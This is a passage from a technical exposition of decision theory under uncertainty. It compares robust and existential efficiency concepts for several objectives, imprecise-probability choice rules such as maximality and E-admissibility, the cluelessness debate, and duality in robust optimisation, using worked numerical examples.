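The difficulty is that the model most favourable to a small change in x depends on which numbers in x go up and which go down. It has high coefficients on those that go up and low coefficients on those that go down. With 30 numbers, there are about a billion patterns of ups and downs.

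With one objective, we can check each edge separately when x is an ordinary corner of the feasible region, where only as many edges meet as there are numbers in x. If no edge leads to an improvement under any model, no combination of edges does either. This shortcut fails with two objectives. For example, if one edge changes the objectives by (2,−1) and another by (−1,2), neither is an improvement, but taking both changes the objectives by (1,1), which is. Hladík showed that the problem with several objectives stays hard even at ordinary corners.

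### Comparing whole outcome sets

Necessary and possible efficiency compare actions under one model at a time. The alternative is to compare the full sets of outcomes that the actions can produce across all the models.

Daishi Kuroiwa and Gue Myung Lee proposed the simplest such comparison in 2012. Each action's worst vector contains the smallest value of each objective, taken separately. An action is called *point-based robust efficient* if no other action's worst vector dominates its own. The worst vectors are (5,5) for A, (2,3) for B, (4,4) for C and (3,3) for D, so only A is point-based robust efficient.

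This rule turns the uncertain problem into an ordinary one with several objectives, so existing methods apply. But C loses to A because of (4,4), an outcome that C has under no model. Bokrantz and Fredriksson object to this kind of caution when the same error affects all the objectives. Their test case is proton therapy for a prostate cancer patient, where one objective is to give the tumour the right dose and the other is mainly to spare the rectum. They allow for 27 positions of the treatment beams: the planned one and every combination of 1 cm shifts along three axes. Any shift affects the tumour and the rectum together, but the point-based rule would protect against a beam that is too far to one side for the tumour and too far to the other side for the rectum. In their view, protecting against such impossible errors makes the treatment worse under the errors that can happen.

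Matthias Ehrgott, Ide and Schöbel proposed a comparison in 2014 that uses only outcomes that can occur. Under their *set-based* rule, x′ beats x if

for every model m there is a model n such that f(x′, m) dominates f(x, n).

In words, every outcome of x′ dominates some outcome of x. The models m and n may differ. An action is set-based robust efficient if no other action beats it.

A's only outcome, (5,5), does not dominate any of C's outcomes, (6,4), (4,6) and (5,6), so A does not beat C. C does not beat A either, because (6,4) does not dominate (5,5). Both A and C therefore survive. B is eliminated because A's (5,5) dominates B's (2,3). Even D beats B, because D's outcomes, (4,4), (3,4) and (4,3), all dominate (2,3). B's (9,8) under m1 makes no difference because the rule is so cautious.

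For the best case, the words "every" and "some" change places between the two actions. Now x′ beats x if

for every model n there is a model m such that f(x′, m) dominates f(x, n).

This means that every outcome of x is worse than some outcome of x′. B's outcome (9,8) dominates every outcome of A, C and D, and nothing dominates (9,8), so only B survives. B would survive however bad its outcomes under the other two models were.

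The definitions look less odd with one objective. Every value of x′ exceeds some value of x exactly when the smallest value of x′ exceeds the smallest value of x, which is the maximin criterion. Every value of x is less than some value of x′ exactly when the largest value of x′ exceeds the largest value of x, which is the maximax criterion. (With infinitely many models, this assumes the smallest and largest values exist.) So each definition contains both "every" and "some", even though one is robust and the other existential.

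Mathematicians who study set-valued functions call the worst-case comparison the upper-type set relation and the best-case comparison the lower-type set relation. The names come from minimisation, where higher values are worse.

Bokrantz and Fredriksson introduced a third worst-case rule, which lies between the point-based and set-based ones. Under this *hull-based* rule, x′ beats x if every outcome of x′ dominates some weighted average of x's outcomes. C is still unbeaten, but only just. The average of its outcomes (6,4) and (4,6) is (5,5), which equals A's outcome, and equal outcomes do not dominate each other. If A were worth (5.1,5.1) under every model, it would beat C under the hull-based rule but still not under the set-based one.

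### Regret vectors and a reference model

Savage's regret also extends to several objectives. Chlumsky-Harttmann describes a version by Patrick Groetzner and Ralf Werner that compares each action with an *ideal point*, the vector of the best values available for each objective under a given model. The ideal points here are (9,8) under m1 and (5,6) under both m2 and m3. Each action's largest shortfalls on the two objectives across the three models are (4,3) for A, (3,3) for B, (3,4) for C and (5,4) for D. Smaller regrets are better, so only B is undominated.

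This worst-case rule chooses B, which the other worst-case rules reject, because only B avoids a large shortfall under m1. However, the rule's use of the ideal point is suspect. Under m2, the 5 in the ideal point comes from A and the 6 comes from C, so the rule penalizes every action for missing a result that no action could have given.

*Light robustness* starts from a reference model, usually the most likely one or the one in which nothing goes wrong. The decision maker picks an action that is efficient under this model, keeps only the actions that come within a chosen tolerance of it under the same model, and applies the set-based rule to those. With m1 as the reference, the efficient action is B at (9,8). At zero tolerance, B is the only candidate. A tolerance of (3,4) adds C, which then beats B. A tolerance of (4,4) also adds A, and A and C survive. The tolerance is therefore how much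 the decision maker would give up, if the reference model is true, for protection in case it is false.

### When each objective has its own uncertainty

The three worst-case rules agree if the uncertainty is separate for each objective, meaning that what is true of one objective doesn't limit what may be true of the others, so every combination is a plausible model. An action's worst vector is then its outcome under one of these models. If the example had a fourth model under which C gave (4,4), A would beat C under all three rules.

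Rahimi and Soleimani-damaneh use investment as an example. A portfolio's expected return depends on estimates of average returns, and its risk depends on estimates of how returns vary together. They treat the two groups of estimates as separately uncertain, which may be reasonable for investment but would not be for the proton beam.

Separate uncertainty also links the set comparisons to the model-by-model ones. Rahimi and Soleimani-damaneh prove, for linear tilts drawn from compact sets, that a necessarily efficient action is also point-based and set-based efficient. The argument for the point-based rule is short:

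1. Some model m* gives action x its worst value on every objective at once.
2. Suppose a rival's worst vector dominates x's worst vector.
3. The rival's outcome under m* is at least as good as its own worst vector, so it dominates x's outcome under m*.
4. Then x is not efficient under m*, and so it is not necessarily efficient.

The mirror image holds for the best case. If a rival dominates x in the model that gives x its best value on every objective, the rival's outcome there also dominates every other outcome x can produce, so x loses the best-case comparison. An action that survives the best-case rule must therefore be possibly efficient.

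Both links can break when one model affects several objectives together. Suppose there are two models and two plans:

| Plan | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| P | (5,1) | (1,5) |
| Q | (2,6) | (6,2) |

Neither plan dominates the other under either model, so both are necessarily efficient. But across models, Q's (2,6) dominates P's (1,5), and Q's (6,2) dominates P's (5,1), so every rule that compares whole outcome sets, including the best-case rule, rejects P. Whether P should be rejected depends on what the agent knows. If nothing distinguishes the two models, Q offers the same kind of gamble as P with one more unit of each objective. If the agent has some reason to expect the first model and cares mostly about the first objective, P is the better plan, but a comparison of outcome sets misses this because it ignores which model produces each outcome.

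### How the concepts fit together

The rules differ in what it takes to discard an action:

| An action goes out if | Survivors |
|---|---|
| under some model, a rival dominates it (necessary efficiency) | none |
| under every model, a rival dominates it (possible efficiency) | A, B, C |
| a rival's worst vector dominates its worst vector (point-based) | A |
| every outcome of a rival dominates some average of its outcomes (hull-based) | A, C |
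| every outcome of a rival dominates one of its outcomes (set-based) | A, C |
| a rival has, for each of its outcomes, an outcome that dominates it (best-case) | B |
| a rival's largest regrets are at least as small on every objective and smaller on one | B |

Necessary efficiency implies possible efficiency. Hull-based efficiency implies set-based efficiency, since ruling out an action is harder when a rival must beat a real outcome than when it may beat an average. No action in the example survives both the set-based and the best-case rule. If an action is removed only when the same rival beats it under both rules, A, B and C all survive. This combined rule suits a decision maker who wants a shorter list but has not yet chosen between caution and optimism.

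Point-based efficiency can keep an action that another action dominates under every model. Suppose one action gives (1,3) under one model and (3,1) under the other, while a second action gives (1,4) and (4,1). The second dominates the first under both models, but both have the worst vector (1,1), so the point-based rule keeps both. Maximin can do the same. Chlumsky-Harttmann notes that point-based efficiency implies hull-based efficiency in the strict versions of the two concepts, where a tie is enough to discard an action.

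Possible efficiency has a different weakness. An action fails the test if, under every model, some rival dominates it, and the rival may differ from model to model. Suppose the agent could also choose an action G, worth (8,7), (4,5) and (5,5). B dominates G under m1 and C dominates it under m2 and m3, so G is not efficient under any model. Yet B is much worse than G under m2, and C is much worse than G under m1, so an agent who does not know the model may have good reason to choose G.

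A safer test discards an action only if a single rival is at least as good in every objective under every model and better in at least one objective under some model. Botte and Schöbel, in *Dominance for multi-objective robust optimization concepts*, define this test by treating each objective under each model as a separate objective. The running example then has six objectives, and A, B and C pass, as does G if it is available. They prove that all strictly robust efficient actions pass, whichever of the standard concepts is used. They also show that, under a compactness condition, each concept has at least one efficient action that passes. A decision maker who likes the point-based rule can therefore keep it and use this test to remove actions such as the one worth (1,3) and (3,1).

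Engau and Sigler's *Pareto Solutions in Multicriteria Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2020) builds a hierarchy of efficient sets from six ordering relations, which vary in how strictly they compare actions across objectives and models. Under a given model, a rival action can be at least as good on every objective, dominate, or be better on every objective. Three of the relations require the rival to meet one of these standards under all models. The other three require it to meet one standard under all models and a stricter one under at least one model.

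On that reading, A beats D by the strictest comparison because it is better on both objectives under all three models. C beats D by a slightly weaker comparison because the two tie on the second objective under m1. A stricter comparison discards fewer actions, so its efficient set contains that of any weaker comparison. Engau and Sigler also cover infinite collections of scenarios and give conditions under which efficient actions exist.

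### What weighted sums miss

A common way to find efficient actions is to combine the objectives into one score and maximise it. When the model is known, a weighted sum is often enough. In a convex problem, where a mixture of two actions does at least as well as the same mixture of their outcomes, every efficient action maximises some weighted sum. When the model is unknown, an action's score becomes its lowest weighted sum across the possible models.

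Bokrantz and Fredriksson prove that this method always chooses a set-based efficient action if the score rises with any improvement in any objective, as a weighted sum does when all the weights are positive. However, the method cannot reach some of the efficient actions.

In the version of the example where A is worth (5.1, 5.1), A scores 5.1 at any weights. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, C scores 4 + 2w under m1 and 6 − 2w under m2, so its worst-case score is never above 5. No choice of weights therefore makes C the best option in the worst case, even though C is set-based efficient.

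Another standard method maximises the worst value of one objective while requiring a minimum level on the other under every model. It also misses C, because it uses only the worst vectors. Scores that favour balanced outcomes miss C as well. Under any concave score, (5,5) scores at least as high as the lower-scoring of (6,4) and (4,6), and (5.1,5.1) scores higher still. Bokrantz and Fredriksson give an example of the same failure in a convex problem, so a short list of actions is not the cause.

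A score that favours lopsided outcomes can select C. One such score for an outcome y is found by subtracting each of C's outcomes from y in turn, taking the smaller of the differences in the two objectives each time, and keeping the largest result. In the worst case, C then scores 0, A −0.9, D −2 and B −3. Bokrantz and Fredriksson use this construction to prove that every set-based efficient action maximises the worst case of some increasing score. The proof has limited practical use because building the score requires already knowing the action, and scores that are not concave are hard to maximise.

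The hull-based rule marks the limit of what concave scores can find. Every hull-based efficient action maximises the worst case of some increasing concave score. Bokrantz and Fredriksson also show that, apart from a technical condition, no wider concept of efficiency has this property. But weighted sums miss some hull-based efficient actions as well. In another of their examples, with the signs reversed and 6 added to every value, there are three plans that the agent may also mix in any proportion:

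| Plan | m1 | m2 | m3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | (4,2) | (2,2) | (2,4) |
| S | (6,0) | (6,3) | (3.5,3) |
| T | (3,3.5) | (3,6) | (0,6) |

R's worst-case weighted sum is 2 whatever the weights are. S's is at least 3 when the first objective has half the weight or more, and T's is at least 3 when it has half or less, so no choice of weights selects R. But R never falls below 2 on either objective, while S can fall to 0 on the second and T to 0 on the first. Any mixture that includes S or T can fall below 2 on at least one objective, so a decision maker who needs at least 2 on both has to choose R. Scoring each outcome by the smaller of its two values would select R, whose worst score is 2, compared with 0 for S and T.

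The choice of score therefore affects how cautious the chosen action is, even among scores that would find the same efficient actions if the model were known. In the proton therapy problem, Bokrantz and Fredriksson found that the score's curvature affected how conservative the treatment plan was.

The averages in the hull-based rule can be read as expected outcomes under probability distributions over the models. An action is hull-based efficient for a set of models exactly when it is set-based efficient for the set of all probability distributions over those models. With one objective, replacing the models with these distributions makes no difference, because the lowest average over all distributions equals the lowest value under any model. With two objectives, it can change the decision. For example, if m1 and m2 each have probability one half, C has an average of (5,5). A, at (5.1,5.1),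 dominates that average but none of the outcomes that C has under a single model.

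## Sets of probabilities: preference under every distribution or under some

An agent often knows something about how likely the models are, but too little to give each one a probability. Suppose evidence has ruled out m3 in the four-action example and shows that m1 has a probability p somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, with m2 true otherwise. The plausible set then contains one probability distribution for each value of p in that range. Statisticians call this a credal set. On the first objective alone, each action has an expected value under each distribution:

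| Action | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 + 7p | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| C | 4 + 2p | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| D | 3 + p | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Action A is best when p is below 3/7, and B is best when p is above it. An agent who settles on p = 0.4 will choose A, but p = 0.5 fits the evidence equally well and makes B the best choice.

### Five rules for choosing

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018; first published in 2007) compares the main rules for this situation. Two of them extend maximin and maximax. *Maximin expected utility* ranks actions by their lowest expected value and picks A, whose lowest is 5. *Maximax expected utility* ranks them by their highest expected value and picks B, whose highest is 6.2. If every distribution over the models is allowed, these rules are the same as ordinary maximin and maximax.

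The other three rules can leave several actions standing:

- *interval dominance* discards an action if some rival's lowest expected value is above its highest;
- *maximality* discards an action if some rival is better under every distribution;
- *E-admissibility* keeps an action only if it is best under at least one distribution.

All three keep A and B and discard D, because D is worth at most 3.6 and A is always worth 5. Interval dominance also keeps C, because C can reach 5.2. Maximality keeps C too, because C is better than A when p is above 0.5 and better than B when p is below 0.4. But E-admissibility discards C, because C is not best under any distribution.

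Interval dominance is a weak test because it uses only the two ends of each range. A copy of C with a fee of 0.1 has values from 4.3 to 5.1. Interval dominance keeps this copy, even though C is better by 0.1 for every p. Maximality discards the copy because it compares the two actions under the same distribution each time.

The statistician Peter Walley explained maximality in terms of prices. He interpreted an action's lowest expected value as the most an agent would pay for it, which is 3.4 for B. The agent prefers one action to another if it would pay something to swap. Swapping D for A gains 2 − p, which is at least 1.4, so the agent would pay up to 1.4. Swapping C for A gains 1 − 2p, which could be a loss of 0.2, so the agent would not pay for that swap.

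The two rules differ in the order of "every" and "some". An action is maximal if, for every rival, there is some distribution under which the action is at least as good as that rival. It is E-admissible if there is some distribution under which it is at least as good as every rival. C is maximal but not E-admissible, because it is at least as good as A only when p is high and at least as good as B only when p is low, and no single p meets both conditions.

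An action can also be best under some distribution without being best under any single model. Action G from the discussion of efficiency is worth 8 under m1 and 4 under m2. It is best under neither, since B is worth 9 under m1 and A is worth 5 under m2. But its expected value, 4 + 4p, is higher than A's when p is above 1/4 and higher than B's when p is below 2/3. If G were available, it would be the best action over most of the range.

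### Best-case choices, worst-case choices and coin tosses

A maximax choice is always E-admissible, because no rival can beat it under the distribution that gives it its highest expected value.

A maximin choice is always maximal, since a rival that was better under every distribution would have a higher lowest expected value, but it need not be E-admissible. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The options are a bet that pays 4 on heads, a bet that pays 4 on tails, a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a sure payment of 2.35. The third bet has a lowest expected value of 2.28, and the first two have much lower ones, so maximin takes the sure payment. But the sure payment is not E-admissible, because one of the bets always has a higher expected value. When the probability of heads is 0.4, the second and third bets are both worth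 2.4, and at every other probability the best bet is worth more than that.

The puzzle disappears if the agent can randomise. If the agent takes the bet on tails with probability 1/5 and the third bet with probability 4/5, the average payoff is 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so this mixture beats the sure payment under every distribution. In the running example, choosing A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4 gives an expected value of 4.25 + 1.75p, which is at least 0.1 higher than C's for every p in the range.

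Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility coincide when the agent may randomise. The reason is von Neumann's minimax theorem. If an action is best under no distribution, then whichever distribution an opponent announces, the agent can name a rival with an advantage over it. The theorem says that the agent can secure an advantage without hearing the announcement, as long as it can use a mixture. (This needs a finite list of actions, or a compact set of them, and a set of distributions that is closed and convex.)

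Under the three set-valued rules (interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility), narrowing the set of distributions can eliminate actions but never add any. For example, if the agent learns that p is at most 0.4, A is better than every other action throughout, and all three rules keep only A. By contrast, maximin and maximax usually select a single action even under complete ignorance, so an observer cannot infer from a single selection how much the agent knows.

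### Unanimous and justifiable preference

Economists have studied the same division by asking which requirements of rational preference an agent must drop. Two standard requirements are *completeness*, which means that the agent can rank any two actions, and *transitivity*, which means that if a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.

In a model that Truman Bewley published as a discussion paper in 1986, an agent prefers one action to another only when it is better under every distribution. This unanimous preference is transitive. If a is at least as good as b under every distribution, and b is at least as good as c under every distribution, then a is at least as good as c under every distribution. The preference is incomplete because the agent cannot rank A and B. The agent doesn't regard them as equally good either. If they were tied, adding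 0.5 to A would make it better than B, but an action worth 5.5 for sure is still not better than B under every distribution, nor is it worse under every distribution.

In a 2011 paper on justifiable preferences, Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper took the opposite approach, in which one distribution in the set is enough to justify a preference. This preference is complete, since any single distribution ranks any two actions, but it is not transitive. Suppose a fee of 0.5 reduces A's value from 5 to 4.5. The agent can justify taking A with the fee over C, since C might be worth only 4.4, and taking C over A without the fee, since C might be worth 5.2. But no distribution in the set justifies taking A with the fee over A without it.

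The two kinds of preference contain the same information, because C is at least as good as A under some distribution exactly when A is not strictly better than C under every distribution. An agent who holds A and makes every justifiable trade might swap A for C and then C for A minus the fee, losing 0.5. An agent with unanimous preferences can lose the same amount if it accepts every trade it doesn't object to. Bewley's solution, called inertia, was to keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution. This prevents the loss, but two agents with the same evidence and tastes will each keep what they started with, even if one has A and the other has B.

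Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler gave one agent two preference relations in their 2010 paper *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. The first contains the comparisons the agent could convince anyone else to accept. It works like Bewley's, so it is transitive and incomplete. The second contains the comparisons the agent acts on. It must agree with the first wherever the first ranks two actions, and it must favour a sure outcome over an uncertain action unless the first ranks the uncertain action higher. Under these conditions, the second relation is maximin expected utility with the same set of distributions. In the example, the first relation ranks A, B and C above D but does not rank them against each other, while the second ranks all four in the order A, C, B, D.

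This second relation is complete and transitive, but it violates independence, the requirement that mixing two actions with the same third action leaves their ranking unchanged. Maximin can rank a coin toss between two actions above both of them, which independence rules out, as it does when one bet pays only under m1 and the other only under m2.

### An optimist and a pessimist in one agent

Maximin expected utility makes the agent averse to unknown odds in every case. But *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences* (Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues, 2022) cites experimental findings that the same person can dislike unknown odds in some choices and like them in others. Its model produces both attitudes by treating belief as the result of a game between two forces, Optimism and Pessimism.

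Optimism moves first and picks a set of distributions from a fixed collection. Pessimism then picks a distribution from that set. The value of an action is

max over sets P in the collection of (min over p in P of the expected value under p).

The model reduces to maximin expected utility when the collection contains a single set, because Optimism then has no choice to make, and to maximax expected utility when every set contains a single distribution, because Pessimism then has none. In all of these cases the preference is complete and transitive, because every action gets a number. Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that the model represents exactly the preferences that satisfy the rest of Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 axioms for maximin expected utility, whether or not they satisfy uncertainty aversion, the axiom in favour of mixing.

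How cautious the agent is depends on how the sets overlap. Suppose Optimism can choose either p from 0.2 to 0.5 or p from 0.3 to 0.6. For B, it chooses the second range, and Pessimism replies with p = 0.3. B is then worth 4.1, C is worth 4.6, and the agent chooses A. If the ranges are instead 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.6, Pessimism's best reply is p = 0.5, so B is worth 5.5 and the agent chooses it. The overlap also affects how the agent values a pair of one-unit bets, one on m1 and one on m2, which together are certain to pay one unit. With the overlapping ranges, it values them at 0.3 and 0.5, which total less than one unit. With the separate ranges, it values them at 0.5 and 0.7, which total more.

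A single agent can also combine the two attitudes by choosing the most favourable set of distributions for each bet, then valuing the bet under the worst distribution in that set. Imagine an urn with balls of ten colours in unknown proportions, and ten sets of distributions, one for each colour, in which that colour has a probability of at least 0.15. For a bet on red, the agent chooses the set for red, and the bet is worth 0.15 of the prize. It would be worth only 0.10 if the urn were known to hold equal numbers of each colour, so the agent prefers the unknown urn. For a bet that any of five colours comes up, the agent can still choose the set for only one colour. The bet is worth 0.15 of the prize, compared with 0.50 for the known urn, so the agent prefers the known urn.

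### When every distribution has to agree

Some ethicists treat maximality as the right rule for choices with very long-range consequences, where it permits nearly everything. In 2021, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen applied it to charity. The indirect effects of a donation may be far larger than its intended effects, and nobody can estimate them well. If the set of distributions is wide enough, donating to prevent malaria is not better under every distribution than donating to grant wishes to sick children, so maximality permits either.

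Suppose a gift does one unit of good for certain, and the expected value of its indirect effects could be anything from −100 to 100. Compared with doing nothing, the gift is worth between −99 and 101. Doubling the certain benefit changes this range to between −98 and 102, which still leaves the two options unranked. Maximin expected utility would select doing nothing and maximax expected utility would select the gift, but each criterion uses only one end of a range that nobody can justify precisely.

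Anthony DiGiovanni extended the problem in a series of posts about unawareness, and DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting that value to be higher, lower or equal.
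3. Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions, because the outcomes we can describe each cover many different futures and there are other outcomes nobody has thought of.

The conclusion is that impartial concern for all consequences does not justify preferring any action to any other. DiGiovanni says that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide action.

DiGiovanni argues that we shouldn't count unknown consequences as zero just because we can't tell which option they favor. Discovering one new consequence should change our view of those we haven't discovered, which breaks the exact balance. He also denies that his argument would make everyday choices impossible, even though people are unaware of many things when they plan a journey or buy a house. In his view, a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the details.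 Fewer of those decisions affect the result in ordinary matters, because we understand the mechanisms better and have a record of success.

The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is a claim about how wide the set of distributions should be. That width is a matter of judgement, and the same rule clearly favours the gift for a reader who thinks that the indirect effects in the example lie between −0.5 and 0.5. DiGiovanni also considers the objection that an agent with gaps in its preferences can lose money through a series of trades. He replies that the objection relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. An agent who remembers having held A can refuse to end up with A minus a fee.

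In August 2026, *Cluelessness Critiques Week* collected replies on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Writers submitted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, gave first prize to Elliott Thornley, who argues against the step from the premises to the conclusion.

Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, considers a proposition X whose probability could be anything from below 0.01 to above 0.99. One option saves 100 lives if X is true, another saves 100 if X is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Neither bet is better than the certain option under every distribution, but the certain option, like C in the running example, is not best under any. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets saves 50 lives on average under every distribution,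 so even someone who prefers an option only when it is better under every distribution must prefer the toss to the certain option. Some impartial preferences are therefore justified.

From this, Thornley argues for a rule close to E-admissibility, under which it is wrong to choose an action that is not best under any distribution in the set, and permissible to choose one that is uniquely best under some distribution in it. Clueless agents would then act almost as if they had picked a plausible distribution and maximised expected value.

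It is less clear that anyone can use the rule. Thornley tested an action by comparing it with slight variants. For example, it is hard to see how reflection could show that giving a charity $5 is better than giving $4.99 and also better than giving $5.01, so the $5 gift seemed to be ruled out. A reader pointed out that this only shows that the gift is not better than its neighbours. It is ruled out only if, under each distribution, some alternative is strictly better. Thornley accepted the criticism and instead asked directly whether reflection could make the action at least joint best, which he admits is much harder.

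Clifton also doubts that being best under one distribution counts for much, and would not let it override other moral considerations. In an example reported by Aldred and Tremlett, staying at a relatively responsible AI laboratory might be best under one plausible distribution but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton's objection seems right if E-admissibility is treated as a positive reason to act. It doesn't affect the narrower point that an agent with access to a coin should not choose the certain option in Thornley's case.

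Magnus Vinding, whose essay shared second place, objects to maximality. If nearly all distributions favour one action by a wide margin and one distribution barely favours the other, maximality gives no preference, but a tiny change in that one distribution creates a full preference. He suggests degrees of preference instead. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of the two actions' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the running example, A's midpoint is 5, B's is 4.8 and the half-widths are 0 and 1.4, so A is preferred to degree 0.14.

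Clifton objected that this measure violates independence. Suppose there are three models and any distribution over them is plausible. One action is worth 4, 0 and 0 under the three models, and another is worth 1 under each. Their midpoints are 2 and 1. Now add background consequences worth −1, 2 and −1 to both. The first action becomes worth 3, 2 and −1, and the second 0, 3 and 0, with midpoints of 1 and 1.5. The preference reverses even though the difference between the actions under each model has not changed. Taking the midpoint of the differences would avoid this, but Clifton notes that it can produce cycles. Aldred and Tremlett report that none of the essays significantly changed the judges' minds.

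### Paying to avoid information

Worst-case rules face a separate objection when choices are made in sequence. Troffaes mentions that Teddy Seidenfeld raised this objection against maximin expected utility when comparing it with E-admissibility. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld later asked in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) when a decision maker would pay not to learn something.

The example with m1 and m2 shows how this happens. The agent can choose between a bet that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and a sure 4.5. The coin is independent of which model is true, so the bet is worth exactly 5 and the agent prefers it. Before choosing, the agent can hear a free report. The report is "match" if the coin landed heads and m1 is true, or if it landed tails and m2 is true. Otherwise it is "mismatch".

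The probability of heads after "match" equals the probability of m1, which is between 0.2 and 0.6. After "mismatch", it equals the probability of m2, which is between 0.4 and 0.8. The bet's lowest expected value is therefore 2 after the first report and 4 after the second. Both are below 4.5, so the agent will give up the bet for the sure 4.5 whichever report comes. An agent that foresees this has a bet worth 5 if it doesn't hear the report and a sure 4.5 if it does, so it would pay up to 0.5 to avoid hearing it.

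Here the evidence widened the action's range of outcomes because the report linked the coin, whose odds the agent knew, to the models, whose odds it did not know. Ruling out models narrows the range, but the report removed no distribution from the set.

An agent with a single probability never has this problem. If p is 0.4, the bet is worth 4 after "match" and 6 after "mismatch". The agent takes the sure 4.5 after "match" and the bet after "mismatch", for an average of 5.25, so the report is worth 0.25. The maximin agent goes wrong because it uses p = 0.2 after "match" and p = 0.6 after "mismatch", and p cannot have both values in a single distribution. The point-based rule for several objectives has a similar flaw, because it combines worst values from different models.

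Maximax expected utility does no better. If the sure amount is 5.5, a maximax agent initially prefers it to the bet, which is worth 5. After the report, the bet could be worth as much as 6 or 8, depending on the report, so the agent switches to the bet, a loss of 0.5 by its earlier valuation. Under maximality or E-admissibility, with the original sure amount of 4.5, both options are permitted after either report, so the agent may keep to its plan but is not required to.

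One remedy is to choose a whole plan in advance and follow it. Taking the bet regardless of the report is worth 5 under every distribution. Every other plan has a lower worst case, including taking the bet only after "mismatch", which can be worth as little as 4.25. Receiving the report can never make the best plan worse, since a plan can always ignore it. But the agent must then keep the bet even when applying its rule afresh would lead it to drop the bet. Infra-Bayesianism, a worst-case theory of learning agents, uses an update rule designed to keep later choices consistent with the original plan.

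The other remedy is to enlarge the set until it contains every combination of later beliefs, including p = 0.2 after "match" with p = 0.6 after "mismatch". Economists call such a set rectangular. Before the report, the bet's worst-case value is then 3, the average of 2 and 4, so the agent takes the sure 4.5 from the start and has no plan to reverse. However, the enlarged set gives heads a probability anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, although the agent knows that the coin is fair.

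A reader suggested the same remedy for a similar problem in Thornley's coin toss. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds one of the two bets and no longer prefers it to saving one life for certain. Thornley replied that the extra distributions would link X to the coin in ways that no amount of reflection would support. Another answer in that exchange was to use the distributions only to describe consistent choices, without claiming that anyone believes them. That may be acceptable for choosing between two bets, but the extra distributions still lead the agent to give up a bet worth 5 for a sure 4.5.

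## Computing worst and best cases, in one step and in many

With four actions and three models, you can find the worst and best cases by reading along the rows of a table. A delivery company with thousands of possible routes, or a robot that acts a hundred times in a row, needs an algorithm. Finding the worst case and finding the best case can take very different amounts of computation.

### One decision

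The best-case problem is to find the largest value of f(a, m) over all actions and all models. The order of the two maximisations makes no difference:

max over a of (max over m of f(a, m)) = max over m of (max over a of f(a, m)).

With a finite list of models, an agent can therefore solve one ordinary problem per model, treating that model as true, and keep the best answer. On the first objective of the running example, the best answer is B, with a value of 9 under m1.

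A maximum over a minimum can't be split up like this, because the best action may change with the model, as it does on the second objective. The agent has to consider all the models at once. If the actions are lists of numbers and everything is linear, it can do this with one linear program that maximises t subject to f(a, m) ≥ t for each model.

When the models form a continuous set, the best case is often harder to optimize than the worst case. Suppose an action is a number x from −2 to 3 and pays cx, where c can be anything from −1 to 1. The worst-case payoff is −|x|, which has a single peak at x = 0. The best-case payoff is |x|, which has peaks of 2 at x = −2 and 3 at x = 3. An algorithm that improves x in small steps finds the worst-case optimum from any starting point, but in the best-case problem it gets stuck at −2 if it starts below 0. If an action consists of several such numbers,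 the number of corners where the algorithm could get stuck doubles with each one.

The same happens with any linear payoff. The minimum of a collection of linear functions is concave, so every local maximum is the overall maximum. The best case instead requires maximising a sum of products of two unknowns, the coefficients and the action. Such *bilinear* problems are NP-hard in general, so a fast method for them would also solve every problem whose proposed answers are quick to check, and nobody has found such a method.

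Some best-case problems with continuous sets are still easy. If x can't be negative and each coefficient has its own interval, every coefficient in the best model is at the upper end of its interval. Beck and Ben-Tal (2009), in *Duality in robust optimization*, find the same pattern when the uncertain coefficients are in the constraints. With non-negative variables and separate intervals, the best-case problem is linear. It stops being convex if the variables may be negative, or if the coefficients lie in a ball instead of intervals.

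Beck and Ben-Tal's example of fitting a linear formula to data shows that the two criteria can favour opposite choices. The coefficients x should make Ax close to b, but the measurements in A may contain errors of total size up to ρ. The robust criterion minimises the largest possible misfit, ‖Ax − b‖ + ρ‖x‖, so it favours small coefficients. Statisticians often add a similar penalty, called regularisation, to stop a formula from fitting the noise in its data. The existential criterion minimises the smallest possible misfit, which is ‖Ax − b‖ − ρ‖x‖, or zero if that is negative. It therefore favours large coefficients, an effect Beck and Ben-Tal call de-regularisation.

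### The worst case as someone else's best case

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program that assigns a value to each resource the original (the *primal*) uses. Beck and Ben-Tal's main theorem is that the dual of the worst-case version of a problem is the best-case version of its dual.

Suppose a manufacturer has 60 hours of machine time. A unit of the first product earns 12 and takes between 2 and 3 hours, and a unit of the second earns 10 and takes exactly 2 hours. In the worst case, the first product earns 4 per hour, compared with 5 for the second. The manufacturer therefore makes 30 units of the second product, which guarantees 300.

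A merchant now offers to rent all 60 hours at a price of y per hour. The manufacturer will accept only if the rent is worth at least as much as making either product. If a unit of the first product takes a hours, the conditions are

a × y ≥ 12 and 2 × y ≥ 10.

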